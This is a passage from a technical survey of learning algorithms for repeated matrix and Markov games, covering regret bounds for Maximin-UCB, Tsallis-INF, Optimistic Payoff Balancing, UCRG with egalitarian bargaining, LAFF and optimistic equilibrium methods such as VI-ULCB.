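The proof follows the one for slot machines. Suppose every upper bound is valid. The best single row guarantees the benchmark, so its lowest upper bound is at least the benchmark. Maximin-UCB plays the row whose lowest upper bound is highest, so the entry that occurs also has an upper bound of at least the benchmark. If that entry's true payoff is Δ below the benchmark, its upper bound must overstate it by at least Δ. The overstatement is at most twice the radius, so the entry can occur only about 24 log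 T / Δ² times. (The printed proof counts the radius once and gets 6 instead of 24.) Each occurrence falls Δ short of the benchmark, so the entry's total shortfall is of order log T / Δ. Adding up the shortfalls of all entries below the benchmark gives the bound, which holds against any opponent.

Tsallis-INF achieves logarithmic regret against the same benchmark in some games without seeing the opponent's actions. It estimates each row's total reward as Exp3 does, and in round t it chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected value of these estimates plus 4√t times the sum of the probabilities' square roots. The logarithmic bound applies to games with a strict pure equilibrium, a pair of actions where either player would do strictly worse by switching alone. The row gap is what the learner loses by switching rows, and the column gap is what the opponent loses by switching columns.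 With two rows, the bound is of order log T divided by the product of the two gaps.

The column gap matters because an opponent must leave its equilibrium column to confuse the learner. Each time it does, the learner's equilibrium row earns more than the game's value by at least the column gap, so a large gap means the opponent gives up a lot against that row.

Ito and colleagues compare the two algorithms on a pair of games in which row 1 and column 1 are the equilibrium and ε is a small positive number:

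| Payoffs in row 1 | Payoffs in row 2 | Bound for Tsallis-INF | Bound for Maximin-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −1, −ε | log T | log T / ε |
| 0, ε | −1, 1 | log T / ε | log T |

In the game with the payoff −ε, Maximin-UCB can lose ε many times before it learns that this entry is below 0. If the opponent answers row 1 with column 1 and row 2 with column 2, the learner never sees the −1 that would show row 2 is worse. Tsallis-INF does better because both gaps are 1. To hide how bad row 2 is, the opponent has to play column 2 often, and row 1 has a payoff of 1 each time it does.

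In the other game the column gap is only ε. The opponent can mix the columns almost equally, which keeps row 2's average reward close to row 1's while giving up little reward. Maximin-UCB observes the columns, so it only has to learn that row 2's reward against column 1 is −1. With ε = 0.01, the bounds differ by a factor of 100 in each game, in opposite directions. It is still an open question whether one learner can achieve both bounds.

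If the game has no pure equilibrium, Tsallis-INF's regret against this benchmark doesn't grow with T. In the server game, the benchmark is 0.25 below the value. With two rows, Tsallis-INF's external regret bound is 4√(2T) + 1, so its shortfall against the benchmark is at most 4√(2T) + 1 − 0.25T, which peaks at 33 detections after 128 nights. This result is mostly due to the low benchmark, because any learner with a √T bound on external regret will eventually beat a target that is below the value by a fixed amount every night.

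The benchmark is least useful in games that require mixing. In the game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, each row can earn 0, so the benchmark is 0 and no learner can have positive regret. Maximin-UCB chooses its row by a fixed rule, and an opponent who can predict the row will pick the column that pays 0. The learner would then earn 2/9 less per round than the value of the game, which is much worse than UCB for matrix games. Maximin-UCB suits games where a single row achieves the value, but not the game that defeats UCB.

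Maximin-LinUCB applies the same rule to bilinear games. It computes the upper bounds from the ellipsoid described earlier, and its regret depends on the dimensions of the actions but not on their number. Its worst-case regret bound is 17d₁d₂√T log T. On a fixed game, its regret is also at most of order (d₁d₂)² log² T / Δ, where Δ is now the smallest positive amount by which any payoff falls below the benchmark. Even with d₁ = d₂ = 3, the worst-case bound exceeds T until T reaches about six million rounds.

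### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

Zhang extends the result for 2×2 games to every finite payoff matrix, without lowering the benchmark. Maiti and colleagues had left this case open. In a larger game, the learner has several errors to correct at once, and some of its estimates are more accurate than others. Optimistic Payoff Balancing uses optimism only for entries with little data and takes small steps for the rest. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the learner plans for H rounds.

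1. **Fill in the table.** An entry with at least h observations gets its plain average, with no bonus. Every other entry gets 1, the highest possible payoff. The threshold is h = 2ℓ², rounded up, where ℓ = log(64nm(H + 1)⁴).

2. **Find a central strategy.** The learner considers all strategies whose guarantee in this matrix is within 2ε of the best, where ε = 1/√ℓ. It chooses the one that maximises the sum of log(ε + probability) over the rows and log(ε + surplus) over the columns. The surplus of a column is what the strategy earns against it above the lowest guarantee allowed. The logarithms penalise values near zero, so the learner avoids the edges of the set. If two rows are identical, for example, any split between them is equally good, and this rule divides the probability evenly.

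3. **Drop what doesn't matter.** The learner removes rows that have very little probability in the central strategy. It also sets aside columns with a clear surplus, since the opponent gains nothing by playing them. The remaining columns are the binding ones, which hold the learner to the value.

4. **Choose the balances to maintain.** An optimal strategy earns the same against every binding column, so the difference between any two of these columns should be zero. Some of these equations follow from others. The learner goes through the columns from the best observed to the worst and adds an equation only if it is independent of the earlier ones even after allowing for estimation error.

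5. **Adjust after every opponent action.** For each chosen equation, the learner may let the difference between the columns drift from zero by up to four times the confidence radius of the less observed column. After each opponent action, it moves the differences in the direction that earns more against that column. Before doing so, it shrinks the estimated effects towards zero by their margins of error, so that noise alone never causes a move.

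6. **Rebuild.** When the count of any entry reaches h, 2h, 4h and so on, the learner repeats the first four steps with all the data from the run and starts adjusting again from the centre.

In the game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, once all four entries have enough data, there is a single equation, in which the difference between the learner's earnings against column 1 and column 2 is p − 1/3. If e is the radius for the less observed column, the learner can move p by up to 4e either way. Ignoring the shrinkage, p rises by 16e² × 2/3 after column 1 and falls by 16e² × 1/3 after column 2. Since e² is of order log T / T, these are the small steps described above, and the learner's uncertainty sets their size.

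The learner doesn't need to know the length of the game. It starts with a run of 2 rounds and squares the run length each time, to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion rounds. Each new run starts without the data from earlier runs.

Zhang proves that for each payoff matrix A there is a finite constant C(A) such that

Nash regret ≤ C(A) · log²(eT) for every T ≥ 1,

against any opponent. The proof first limits the cost of the optimistic entries. Each entry is optimistic for at most h observations, and each observation overstates the payoff by at most 2. For n rows and m columns, the total is at most 2nmh, which is of order log² T.

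The rest of the proof considers the rounds between two rebuilds and tracks a quantity V for the cost of estimation errors and a quantity U for how far the opponent's choices are out of balance. The learner's steps earn extra reward from any lasting imbalance, so its loss is at most b(ℓ + V) − U, where b depends only on the game. An opponent can make V large in two ways. It can play poorly observed columns, but their counts then soon reach the next threshold and trigger a rebuild. Or it can lean persistently towards certain columns, which makes U large as well. Zhang shows that V ≤ a(ℓ + εU), for another constant a. Substituting this into the bound gives

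loss ≤ b(1 + a)ℓ + (abε − 1)U.

Once ε is below 1/(ab), the last term can't be positive, and the opponent gains nothing by being unbalanced. Each stretch between rebuilds then adds at most order log T to the regret, and there are only order log T stretches. The restarts add only a constant factor, because log² H quadruples with every new run, so the last run accounts for most of the sum.

### How large the constant can be

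The theorem does not bound C(A), and judging by the proof, it can be enormous. The proof requires ε = 1/√ℓ to be below 1/(ab), and ℓ grows only with the logarithm of H. In a 2×2 game, this takes about 18 billion rounds when ab = 10 and more than 10⁴² rounds when ab = 20. For shorter runs, the bound holds only because C(A) is large enough to cover losing 2 points in every round.

The data requirements are high as well. In a 2×2 game, h is 4,982 for the run of 65,536 rounds and 17,773 for the run of 4.3 billion. In the game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, the four entries together are 3 below their optimistic values, so the proof allows a loss of up to 3h, or about 53,000, for filling in the table in the longer run. UCB for matrix games loses only about 29,000 to the two-phase opponent over 4.3 billion rounds. The actual loss of Optimistic Payoff Balancing could be much lower than its bound, but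 Zhang reports no simulations.

The constant has to depend on the game. Two slot machines whose payouts differ by 1/√T form a matrix game with one column and force a loss of order √T, so the constant must grow without limit as the machines become harder to tell apart. Maiti and colleagues' bound for full matrix feedback can also grow exponentially with the number of rows the equilibrium uses. They saw no such growth in simulations of diagonal games with up to 100 actions per player, where their learner's regret grew more slowly than that of Hedge or the estimated equilibrium. They suggest that well-conditioned matrices, which are common in practice, may avoid the exponential factor.

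These learners also gain little against a weak opponent, because they stay close to the equilibrium when they adjust. It is an open question whether one learner can have both Nash regret that grows only like a power of log T and external regret of order √T.

### When the opponent's actions are hidden

If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, regret of order √T is unavoidable in some fixed games. Ito and colleagues use a game in which one row gives the learner 0 in both columns, and the other gives 0 in column 1 and −1 in column 2. The learner doesn't know which row is safe. The opponent plays column 2 with probability 1/√T, so the risky row's average payoff is −1/√T.

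Each reward is 1 or −1 at random, and its average is the game's payoff. In T rounds, a learner who sees only these rewards can't reliably detect a difference of 1/√T between the rows. So in at least one of the two possible games, it plays the risky row in a twelfth of the rounds or more and loses at least √T/12, which is about 83 after a million rounds and 8,300 after ten billion. The game never changes and its payoffs are far apart, so the learner has trouble only because the opponent rarely plays the column that matters.

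With informed feedback, the learner knows when column 2 has occurred. It loses only when it plays the risky row and column 2 occurs, and every such round gives it evidence about that entry, which is −1. Maximin-UCB stops playing the risky row after at most about 550 of these rounds in a game of ten billion rounds.

A strict pure equilibrium removes the √T, but the learner still loses something by not seeing the opponent's actions. Ito and colleagues prove that such an uninformed learner can be forced to lose an amount of order 1/(row gap × column gap) once T is large enough. When both players use Tsallis-INF, the bound depends on the sum of the inverse gaps instead. If both gaps are 0.01, the first expression is 10,000 and the sum is 200, before constants and logarithms. A learner can therefore lose far more to an opponent who hides its best column than to one who is learning by the same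 rule.

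## Two learners seeking a fair split in general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a learner facing a strong opponent cannot hope for more than the value. In a general-sum game, two players who cooperate can often both earn far more than their maximin values, so a learner that only protects its maximin value may miss most of what the game offers. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, give this example, in which player 1 chooses the row and each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

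| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| D | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Each player earns more from D than from C whatever the other does. So (D, D) is the only equilibrium of a single round, and it pays 0.3 each, which is also each player's maximin value. Both would earn 0.8 by playing C, and they can do better still by taking turns. If they play (C, D) in 18 of every 35 rounds and (D, C) in the other 17, each earns 32.4 over the 35 rounds, or about 0.926 a round. (Tossou and colleagues print 23/25, which is 0.92.)

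### The egalitarian bargaining solution

Taking turns in these proportions is the egalitarian bargaining solution (EBS) of the game. A player's advantage is its average payoff minus its maximin value. The EBS makes the smaller of the two advantages as large as possible. If several ways of playing achieve this, the EBS is the one that gives the better-off player the most.

In the example, the advantages of players 1 and 2 are −0.2 and 1.5 at (C, D), and 1.5 and −0.3 at (D, C). Playing (C, D) with weight w and (D, C) with weight 1 − w gives player 1 an advantage of 1.5 − 1.7w and player 2 an advantage of 1.8w − 0.3. These are equal at w = 18/35. Maximising the total payoff would be simpler, but it selects (C, D), which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.1, less than it can guarantee on its own.

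Selfish players can sustain such a split if they play repeatedly. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, compute strategies in which each player follows an agreed sequence and answers any deviation by holding the other player to its maximin value. In the example, a player gains at most 0.3 by deviating once and loses about 0.63 in a single round of punishment. The folk theorem, a classic result on repeated games, extends this to every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player more than its maximin value. There are usually infinitely many such pairs, so two learners need a rule for choosing the same one. They can both aim for the EBS, which always exists and has unique payoffs.

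The EBS is also easy to find when the payoffs are known. The payoff pairs that two players can reach by mixing joint actions form a polygon, and the EBS lies on its edge, so it never needs more than two joint actions. The two players' advantages are equal unless a single joint action already gives one player the most it can get without pushing the other below its maximin value. In that case the other player may have a larger advantage, and this exception causes most of the trouble for a learner.

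The EBS depends on the units in which each player measures its payoffs. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which friends A and B can reach the payoff pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 5), and get nothing if they don't agree. The EBS plays (1, 0) five times out of six and (0, 5) otherwise, which gives each of them 5/6. If B's payoffs are divided by five, the EBS plays each of the two outcomes half the time, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 2.5 in the old units. The EBS therefore only makes sense as a fair split if the two players' payoffs are comparable. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' advantages, gives the second split in both cases. However, new options can leave a player worse off under the Nash solution, which never happens under the EBS.

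### Two plausible games, two fair splits

In a zero-sum game, the matrix of upper bounds U is the best case for the learner. With two sets of payoffs, the upper bounds are still the best case for both players as long as the way they play stays fixed. But the fair way to play changes with the payoffs, and the players can disagree about which plausible game they would like to be in. Here is a 2×2 version of a game by Tossou and colleagues, where ε is a small bonus that may or may not exist:

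| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε |
| Row 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both maximin values are 0.5. If ε is zero, player 1 earns 0.5 whatever happens, so nothing can improve the smaller advantage. The tie-breaking rule then gives player 2 as much as possible, and the fair split is (0.5, 1). For any ε above zero, only the cell with the bonus raises player 1 above its maximin value, and mixing in any other cell would lower player 1's advantage, so the fair split is (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε). Raising two payoffs by a small ε therefore lowers player 2's payoff by almost half a point per round.

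When the intervals are wide enough to include both games, player 1 prefers the one with the bonus and player 2 prefers the one without it. No game in the confidence set is the most favourable for both players.

The two possible mistakes also cause very different losses. If ε is 0.01 and the game lasts 1,000 rounds, player 2 loses 500 when the players go for a bonus that does not exist, whereas player 1 loses 10 when they ignore a bonus that does exist. A learner that wants to keep both players' losses small should therefore ignore a possible bonus until it matters, and the algorithm of Tossou and colleagues has a special rule for this.

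### The algorithm

Tossou and colleagues call their algorithm UCRG, for Upper Confidence for Repeated Games. Two copies of it play each other, and after every round both see both actions and both rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. (The payoffs in the first example would have to be divided by 1.8.) Each copy does the following:

1. **Take the upper bounds** of both players' payoffs for every joint action.
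2. **Estimate the maximin values cautiously.** For each player, it finds the maximin strategy for the upper bounds, then works out what this strategy would earn against the worst reply if every payoff were at its lower bound. This is the estimate of that player's maximin value.
3. **Search pairs.** It subtracts the estimates from the upper bounds to get optimistic advantages. For every pair of joint actions, it computes the weight that makes the smaller advantage largest, and it keeps the best pair. In a 3×3 game there are 45 candidates, counting single joint actions.
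4. **Play the mix** until the count of some joint action doubles, then start again.

An advantage is a payoff minus a maximin value, so optimism about it requires a high payoff and a low maximin value. Step 2 is needed because computing the maximin value from the upper bounds alone would make it too high. The estimate in step 2 is never above the true value, because a strategy that earns x when all payoffs are at their lower bounds earns at least x in the true game. In the 2×2 game solved by hand earlier, where the true value is 0.4 and the value of U is 0.55, the learner's strategy earns 0.2 against column 1 and 0.3 against column 2 at the lower bounds, so the estimate is 0.2. The gap between the estimate and the true value is at most twice the average radius of the entries used in the calculation, here 0.35, and it closes as data arrive.

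The copies depart from the mix in three cases, all of which depend on a tolerance that shrinks like the cube root of 1/t, where t is the round number.

- **The maximin estimate is too uncertain.** If twice the average radius behind it exceeds the tolerance, the copies play one of the uncertain joint actions responsible, choosing the one the calculation relies on most.
- **The payoffs of the fair mix are too uncertain.** They do the same for the joint actions in the mix.
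- **A small error could cost one player a lot.** The copies look for a joint action that leaves one player within the tolerance of its fair advantage and gives the other player more than its fair advantage. If they find one, they play it instead of the mix.

The last rule handles the ambiguous game. As long as the possible bonus is smaller than the tolerance, the copies play the cell with payoffs (0.5, 1). Player 1 gives up at most the tolerance, and player 2 doesn't lose half a point for a bonus that may not exist. But playing this cell provides no data about the bonus, so the tolerance would eventually fall below the uncertainty about it. Under the second rule, the copies then go back to collecting data.

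For a 2×2 game and 99% confidence, the tolerance is about 0.35 in round 1,000, and a joint action needs about 175 observations to satisfy it. In round 1,000,000, the tolerance is about 0.036 and a joint action needs about 17,900 observations. If all four joint actions have to meet this tolerance, the copies use about 7% of the million rounds to collect data.

### Coordinating without messages

A fair mix only works if both players switch at the same time. If player 1 plays C when player 2 expects D, they get (C, C) or (D, D) instead of the outcomes they planned. The copies avoid this without exchanging messages because they have seen the same actions and rewards, and so compute the same bounds, mix and epochs. Tossou and colleagues assume that, before the game, the players share a numbering of the players and joint actions, which they use to break ties.

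The copies don't randomise either. In each round they choose the joint action that keeps the frequencies in the current epoch closest to the target weights. With weights of 18/35 and 17/35, they alternate between (C, D) and (D, C), with one extra (C, D) in every 35 rounds. The printed pseudocode mistakenly selects the joint action whose own frequency is already closest to its target, so an unplayed joint action with a target of zero would always qualify. The accompanying explanation makes the intended rule clear.

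### The regret bound

The regret of a player is T times its payoff under the EBS minus its total reward, and the bound covers whichever player has the larger regret. In the 2019 version, Tossou and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most of order

(|A| ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where |A| is the number of joint actions. The players don't need to know T. The 2020 version replaces ln T by ln ln T and lowers the constant in front from 12 to 5.

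The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses, one that grows with the tolerance and one that shrinks with it. In ordinary rounds, each player earns at least its fair payoff minus four times the tolerance, apart from the usual loss from overestimated payoffs. The players also lose reward in the rounds they use to collect data, and the number of these rounds is proportional to |A| divided by the square of the tolerance. With a tolerance proportional to (|A|/T)^(1/3), both losses grow like |A|^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

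The bound is not very informative for games of moderate length. In a 2×2 game with 99% confidence, the 2020 version limits the regret to about 47,000 after 100,000 rounds. That is close to 50,000, the most player 2 could lose in that time in the ambiguous game without the bonus. The bound falls to about 0.21 per round after a million rounds and 0.02 after a billion.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

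Tossou and colleagues prove that the factor T^(2/3) is unavoidable, using the ambiguous game with any number of actions. On average, one known cell pays (0.5, 1) and all others pay (0.5, 0.5). With probability 1/2, one of the other cells, chosen at random, pays both players a bonus of ε.

The players can find out whether there is a bonus only by trying the other cells, and they need about 1/ε² observations of each. Player 2 loses half a point in every round of this search if there is no bonus. If there is a bonus and they don't search, player 1 loses ε in every round. The two losses are about equal when ε is near (|A|/T)^(1/3), which is 0.016 for four joint actions and a million rounds. Searching then takes about 16,000 rounds, and player 1 loses about 16,000 points if there is a bonus and they don't search. The theorem gives a lower bound of order |A|^(1/3)T^(2/3), which matches the upper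 bound except for the logarithm.

A slot-machine learner also needs about 1/ε² plays to detect a difference of ε, so the payoffs of the ambiguous game are no harder to estimate than those of slot machines. But each play of the worse machine loses only ε, so the search loses about 1/ε in total, and the worst-case loss over T plays is about √T. The slower rate in the ambiguous game comes from the benchmark, because the fair payoff of player 2 jumps when ε goes from zero to slightly above zero.

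Other bargaining solutions may have the same problem. Under the Nash bargaining solution with a tiny bonus, the players would play the two good cells about equally often, and player 2 would get about 0.75 per round, still about a quarter of a point less than at (0.5, 1). Tossou and colleagues leave open whether learners can reach the Nash solution when they don't know the payoffs.

The experiments compare UCRG with explore-then-commit, which tries every joint action equally often, computes the EBS of the estimated game and plays it. In the 2×2 ambiguous game without a bonus, over 100,000 rounds and 50 runs, the regret of explore-then-commit could grow in proportion to T because player 1's four estimated payoffs are never exactly equal. By symmetry, the highest estimate belongs to one of the three worthless cells about three times in four, and the estimated EBS then plays that cell almost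 all the time. UCRG avoids this through its third departure rule. It also had lower regret in a variant of rock-paper-scissors that wasn't built to cause this problem.

### Safety against an arbitrary opponent

Against an opponent that is not a copy, Tossou and colleagues measure how far the learner falls short of its maximin value and call this shortfall safety regret. The learner drops the fair split and plays only the optimistic maximin strategy from step 2. It applies the rule of UCB for matrix games to its own payoffs and updates the strategy when a count doubles. The 2019 version proves a safety regret of order √(|A|T), up to logarithms, against any opponent who cannot see the learner's random draws. For four joint actions and a million rounds, √(|A|T) is 2,000, whereas |A|^(1/3)T^(2/3), the order of the regret for learning the fair split, is about 15,900.

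The 2020 version states a better bound, with |A| replaced by the number of the learner's own actions. To get it, the learner keeps counts and averages for each of its own actions instead of each joint action. This step looks doubtful because it turns the learner into the naive UCB learner, which ignores the opponent's actions and lost to the best responder in every round in the experiments of O'Donoghue and colleagues, so the 2019 bound is more reliable.

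### When the players can't see each other's rewards

The fair split depends on both players' payoffs, so a copy that saw only its own rewards could not compute it. Asking the other player for its payoffs would not help, because players could gain by lying. If friend B in the earlier example reports a payoff of 1 for the outcome that is worth 5 to B, the EBS of the reported game gives B an average of 2.5 instead of 5/6.

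Less information can be enough for a different goal. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025), the agents coordinate through a one-bit signal, and their regret grows like log T. Regret is measured against the joint action with the highest total payoff, and that joint action must be unique. In the first example, this benchmark would be (C, D) in every round, and player 1 would earn 0.1.

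### Knowing a copy from a stranger

UCRG also needs to know whether it is playing a copy of itself. It does not punish deviations, so a different opponent could exploit it. In the first example, if player 1 keeps to the alternation while player 2 always plays D, player 2 earns about 1.07 a round, more than its fair share of 0.926, and player 1 earns about 0.20, less than its maximin value.

Tossou and colleagues remark that the learner could check whether the opponent is a copy. Since copies don't randomise, the learner can predict a copy's next action exactly, so the first wrong action shows that the opponent isn't a copy. The learner can then switch to its maximin strategy after one bad round. But this test also rejects other opponents who would have cooperated. A partner who wants the same alternation but starts with (D, C) fails in the first round, and both players end up with 0.3.

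DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, start from this limitation, noting that UCRG is not guaranteed to cooperate with anyone but itself, and that it neither learns the best response to an unfamiliar opponent nor takes advantage of one that adapts. Their own algorithm, LAFF, is for games with known payoffs and opponents of unknown type, and it is optimistic about the opponent's type. It has a list of strategies, each suited to one type of opponent, and starts with the one that would earn the most if the opponent were of the right type. When its average reward falls clearly below what that strategy should earn, it moves to the next.

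DiGiovanni and Tewari illustrate exploitation with the game of Chicken:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Action 2 | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The EBS alternates between the two unequal cells, which gives each player an average of 0.625. A column player who commits to action 2 earns 1 a round against a learner that replies optimally, since the learner's best reply is action 1. If the learner instead keeps playing its half of the alternation, the committed player earns 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.5, which is less than it would earn by alternating. Refusing to reward this bullying lowers the learner's own average from 0.25 to 0.125. In games where this is not enough to deter commitment, LAFF adds rounds of punishment.

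LAFF tries the most selfish agreement it can enforce before it offers the EBS, so against an opponent who accepts anything, it plays action 2 itself and leaves the opponent with 0.25. Its regret grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, against three kinds of opponent: those with a fixed strategy and a short memory, those who learn to reply to a consistent partner, and hostile ones. The guarantee has to exclude opponents that LAFF treats as exploiters, because a learner that punishes some opponents can't also earn the most possible against them.

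*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that no learner can reliably cooperate with every partner that adapts to it, even if the learner knows the payoffs.

UCRG handles unknown payoffs with a known partner, and LAFF handles an unknown partner with known payoffs. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* lists combining the two as an open problem: finding one algorithm that reaches efficient bargains with its copies and adapts to other players while it learns the payoffs. The survey describes a partial answer for symmetric games, Foolproof Cooperative Learning. Each player estimates the payoffs of cooperating, deviating and being punished, then computes the shortest punishment that makes deviating unprofitable. All players have to explore at the same time, so that nobody mistakes exploring for deviating. If two copies aim for different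 cooperative outcomes, each treats the other as deviating, and they can punish each other indefinitely.

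## Optimistic equilibria with many players and many states

UCRG looks for a fair split between two players. Algorithms for games with more players or many states usually look for an equilibrium instead, computed in the game whose payoffs are the upper bounds. In a zero-sum game this equilibrium is the best case for the learner, but in a general-sum game higher payoffs can lead to worse equilibria, as they did for the two firms that shared data, and the players may never find out.

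### An overestimate that nobody corrects

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since a lone defector would get 2 instead of 3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but each player gets only 1.

Suppose the players know every payoff except a lone defector's, which is 2 but has an upper bound of 4. In the game of upper bounds, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is its only equilibrium. So both players defect, and neither sees a lone defector's payoff again. The upper bound stays at 4, and over 1,000 rounds each player earns 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would earn by cooperating.

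A slot-machine learner corrects an overestimate by acting on it, but the players don't. To correct theirs, one of them would have to cooperate, and the overestimate is the reason neither does.

The players could instead pick the plausible game whose best equilibrium gives the highest payoffs. They would then assume that a lone defector gets at most 3, so both would cooperate and get 3 each. But if a lone defector really got 4, each player could gain 1 per round by defecting, and they would never discover this either if they always cooperated. The algorithms in this section use the upper bounds because these at least guarantee that nobody can gain much by deviating.

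### What a player can gain by deviating

Let π be an equilibrium of the game of upper bounds, and suppose all the players follow it. Write Uᵢ(a) and Lᵢ(a) for the upper and lower bounds on player i's payoff when the players choose the joint action a. If every true payoff lies inside its interval, then player i's gain from switching to another strategy has a simple limit:

1. The true payoff of the new strategy is at most its payoff under the upper bounds.
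2. Under the upper bounds, the new strategy earns at most as much as π, because π is an equilibrium of that game.
3. The true payoff of π is at least its payoff under the lower bounds.

Player i therefore gains by deviating at most the average of Uᵢ(a) − Lᵢ(a), the width of the player's own interval, over the joint actions a that π produces. The bound does not depend on the uncertainty about the deviation.

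In the example, suppose the interval for mutual defection runs from 0.9 to 1.1. No player can then gain more than 0.2 by deviating, even though the interval for a lone defector still reaches 4. A player who cooperated alone would in fact lose 1. The players have found a true equilibrium, but they would prefer a different one.

The argument never compares equilibria of different games, so it doesn't need higher payoffs to mean better equilibria, and it works for any number of players. Each round narrows the intervals for the joint action played, so the counting argument from the zero-sum case applies. With m players who have A₁, …, Aₘ actions, the gaps over T rounds add up to order √(A₁A₂⋯Aₘ · T), up to logarithms. The players also know the widths of their intervals, so they can afterwards pick the round with the smallest guaranteed gap.

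### Games in which actions change the state

In a Markov game, the joint action affects both the rewards and the next state. If the intruder gets into the mail server undetected tonight, it may have passwords tomorrow, and the defender then faces a different payoff table. An episode usually lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and then the game restarts.

A learner that wants an equilibrium of the whole episode works backwards:

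1. At the last step, it adds a bonus to each estimated reward to get an upper bound and subtracts the bonus to get a lower bound.
2. In each state, it finds an equilibrium of the upper bounds. The expected upper and lower payoffs under this equilibrium become the state's upper and lower values.
3. One step earlier, it adds to each reward the average value of the next state, using the observed frequencies of the next states. It does this once with upper values and a positive bonus, and once with lower values and a negative bonus.
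4. It solves these games in turn and continues until it reaches the first step.

Suppose a pair of actions earned 0.5 each time and led to a calm state 90 times and a breached state 10 times. If the upper values of these states are 0.8 and 0.3, their weighted average is 0.75. With a bonus of 0.1, the upper bound for the pair is 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.1 = 1.35. If the lower values are 0.6 and 0.1, their weighted average is 0.55, and the lower bound is 0.5 + 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.95. The gap of 0.4 between the bounds is the gap of 0.2 between the two averages plus twice the bonus, so uncertainty accumulates from the end of the episode to the beginning.

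Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, prove the guarantee by induction over the steps. Suppose each upper value at the next step is at least what a player could earn from there by any deviation. The bonus is at least as large as the error from the estimated frequencies, so the upper bounds at the current step are also at least what the best deviation earns. Since the players choose an equilibrium of these bounds, no deviation earns more than the state's upper value. The lower values are at most what the players earn by not deviating. The Nash gap over the episode is therefore at most the difference between the upper and lower values of the first state.

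The bonus has to be of order H√(S/count), where S is the number of states. The factor H comes from the size of the future rewards. The factor √S is there because the learner computes the next states' values from the same data as the frequencies, so the bonus must cover every set of values the learner could compute.

With this bonus, the algorithm Multi-Nash-VI finds an equilibrium with a Nash gap of at most ε after about H⁴S²A₁⋯Aₘ/ε² episodes, up to constant and logarithmic factors. All the players have to follow the algorithm.

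### One player against an arbitrary opponent

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) controls only one player. If it has rarely seen a joint action in some state, it assumes that this action leads to the highest possible reward from then on. It plays a maximin strategy for the resulting game and replaces the assumption with data once it has enough observations. After a polynomial number of rounds, its average reward is close to the most it could guarantee if it knew the game.

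*Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) points out that this guarantee holds even against an adversarial opponent but doesn't directly show that two copies of R-MAX would find an equilibrium. The guarantee's benchmark is the value of the game, and as in games without states, low Nash regret does not bound the Nash gap.

*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) improves on R-MAX's regret bound with the UCSG algorithm. UCSG plays a zero-sum Markov game that never restarts, and rebuilds its confidence set whenever the count of a state and joint action doubles. To find the best case, it solves an enlarged game in which the learner chooses both its action and the probabilities of the next state, within their confidence intervals. The opponent still tries to minimise the learner's reward, so the learner is optimistic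 only about how the states change.

No learner can do well in every game of this kind. Suppose the opponent can lock the learner into a bad state forever. The learner doesn't know this at the start, and a single visit costs it reward in every later round. Wei and colleagues therefore assume one of two things about the game:

- **Weaker assumption.** Whatever the opponent does, the learner has some way to reach any state within D steps on average. The regret is then of order (DS²AT²)^(1/3), where A is the number of joint actions.
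- **Stronger assumption.** The game reaches every state within D steps on average, whatever either player does. The regret is then of order D³S⁵A + DS√(AT).

The bound under the stronger assumption grows more slowly, but it has a large constant term, which is 400 million with ten states, four joint actions and D = 10. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, the other bound is smaller until about 170 billion rounds.

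UCSG can also find a good strategy offline, when the learner controls both players. The opponent then plays an optimistic best response to the learner, assuming the plausible game that is best for itself. Only the learner's strategy is near-optimal at the end, so finding a near-optimal strategy for the opponent takes a second run.

### One learner for both players

Bai and Jin's algorithm VI-ULCB controls both sides of a zero-sum Markov game and looks for strategies that neither side can exploit. The row player uses the upper bounds on its reward, and the column player, who wants that reward to be low, uses the lower bounds. Each player is therefore optimistic about its own prospects, and both may expect to win. Because their payoff tables differ, the algorithm solves a general-sum game in each state, although the real game is zero-sum.

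The proof needs the upper bound to cover the best reply to the column player's current strategy, and the lower bound to cover the best reply to the row player's. Bounds that only enclose the value of the game would not be enough. Because the bounds cover best replies, self-play can protect the learner against a strong opponent it has never met.

Solving a general-sum game in every state is expensive. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to a group of problems for which researchers expect no polynomial-time method. Practical methods such as the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually find a solution quickly, but they have no such guarantee. Bai and Jin give two ways to avoid the difficulty:

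- **Explore first.** The learner first collects data about all states, then solves the estimated zero-sum game by linear programming and plays the solution for the remaining episodes. This takes polynomial time, but the regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.
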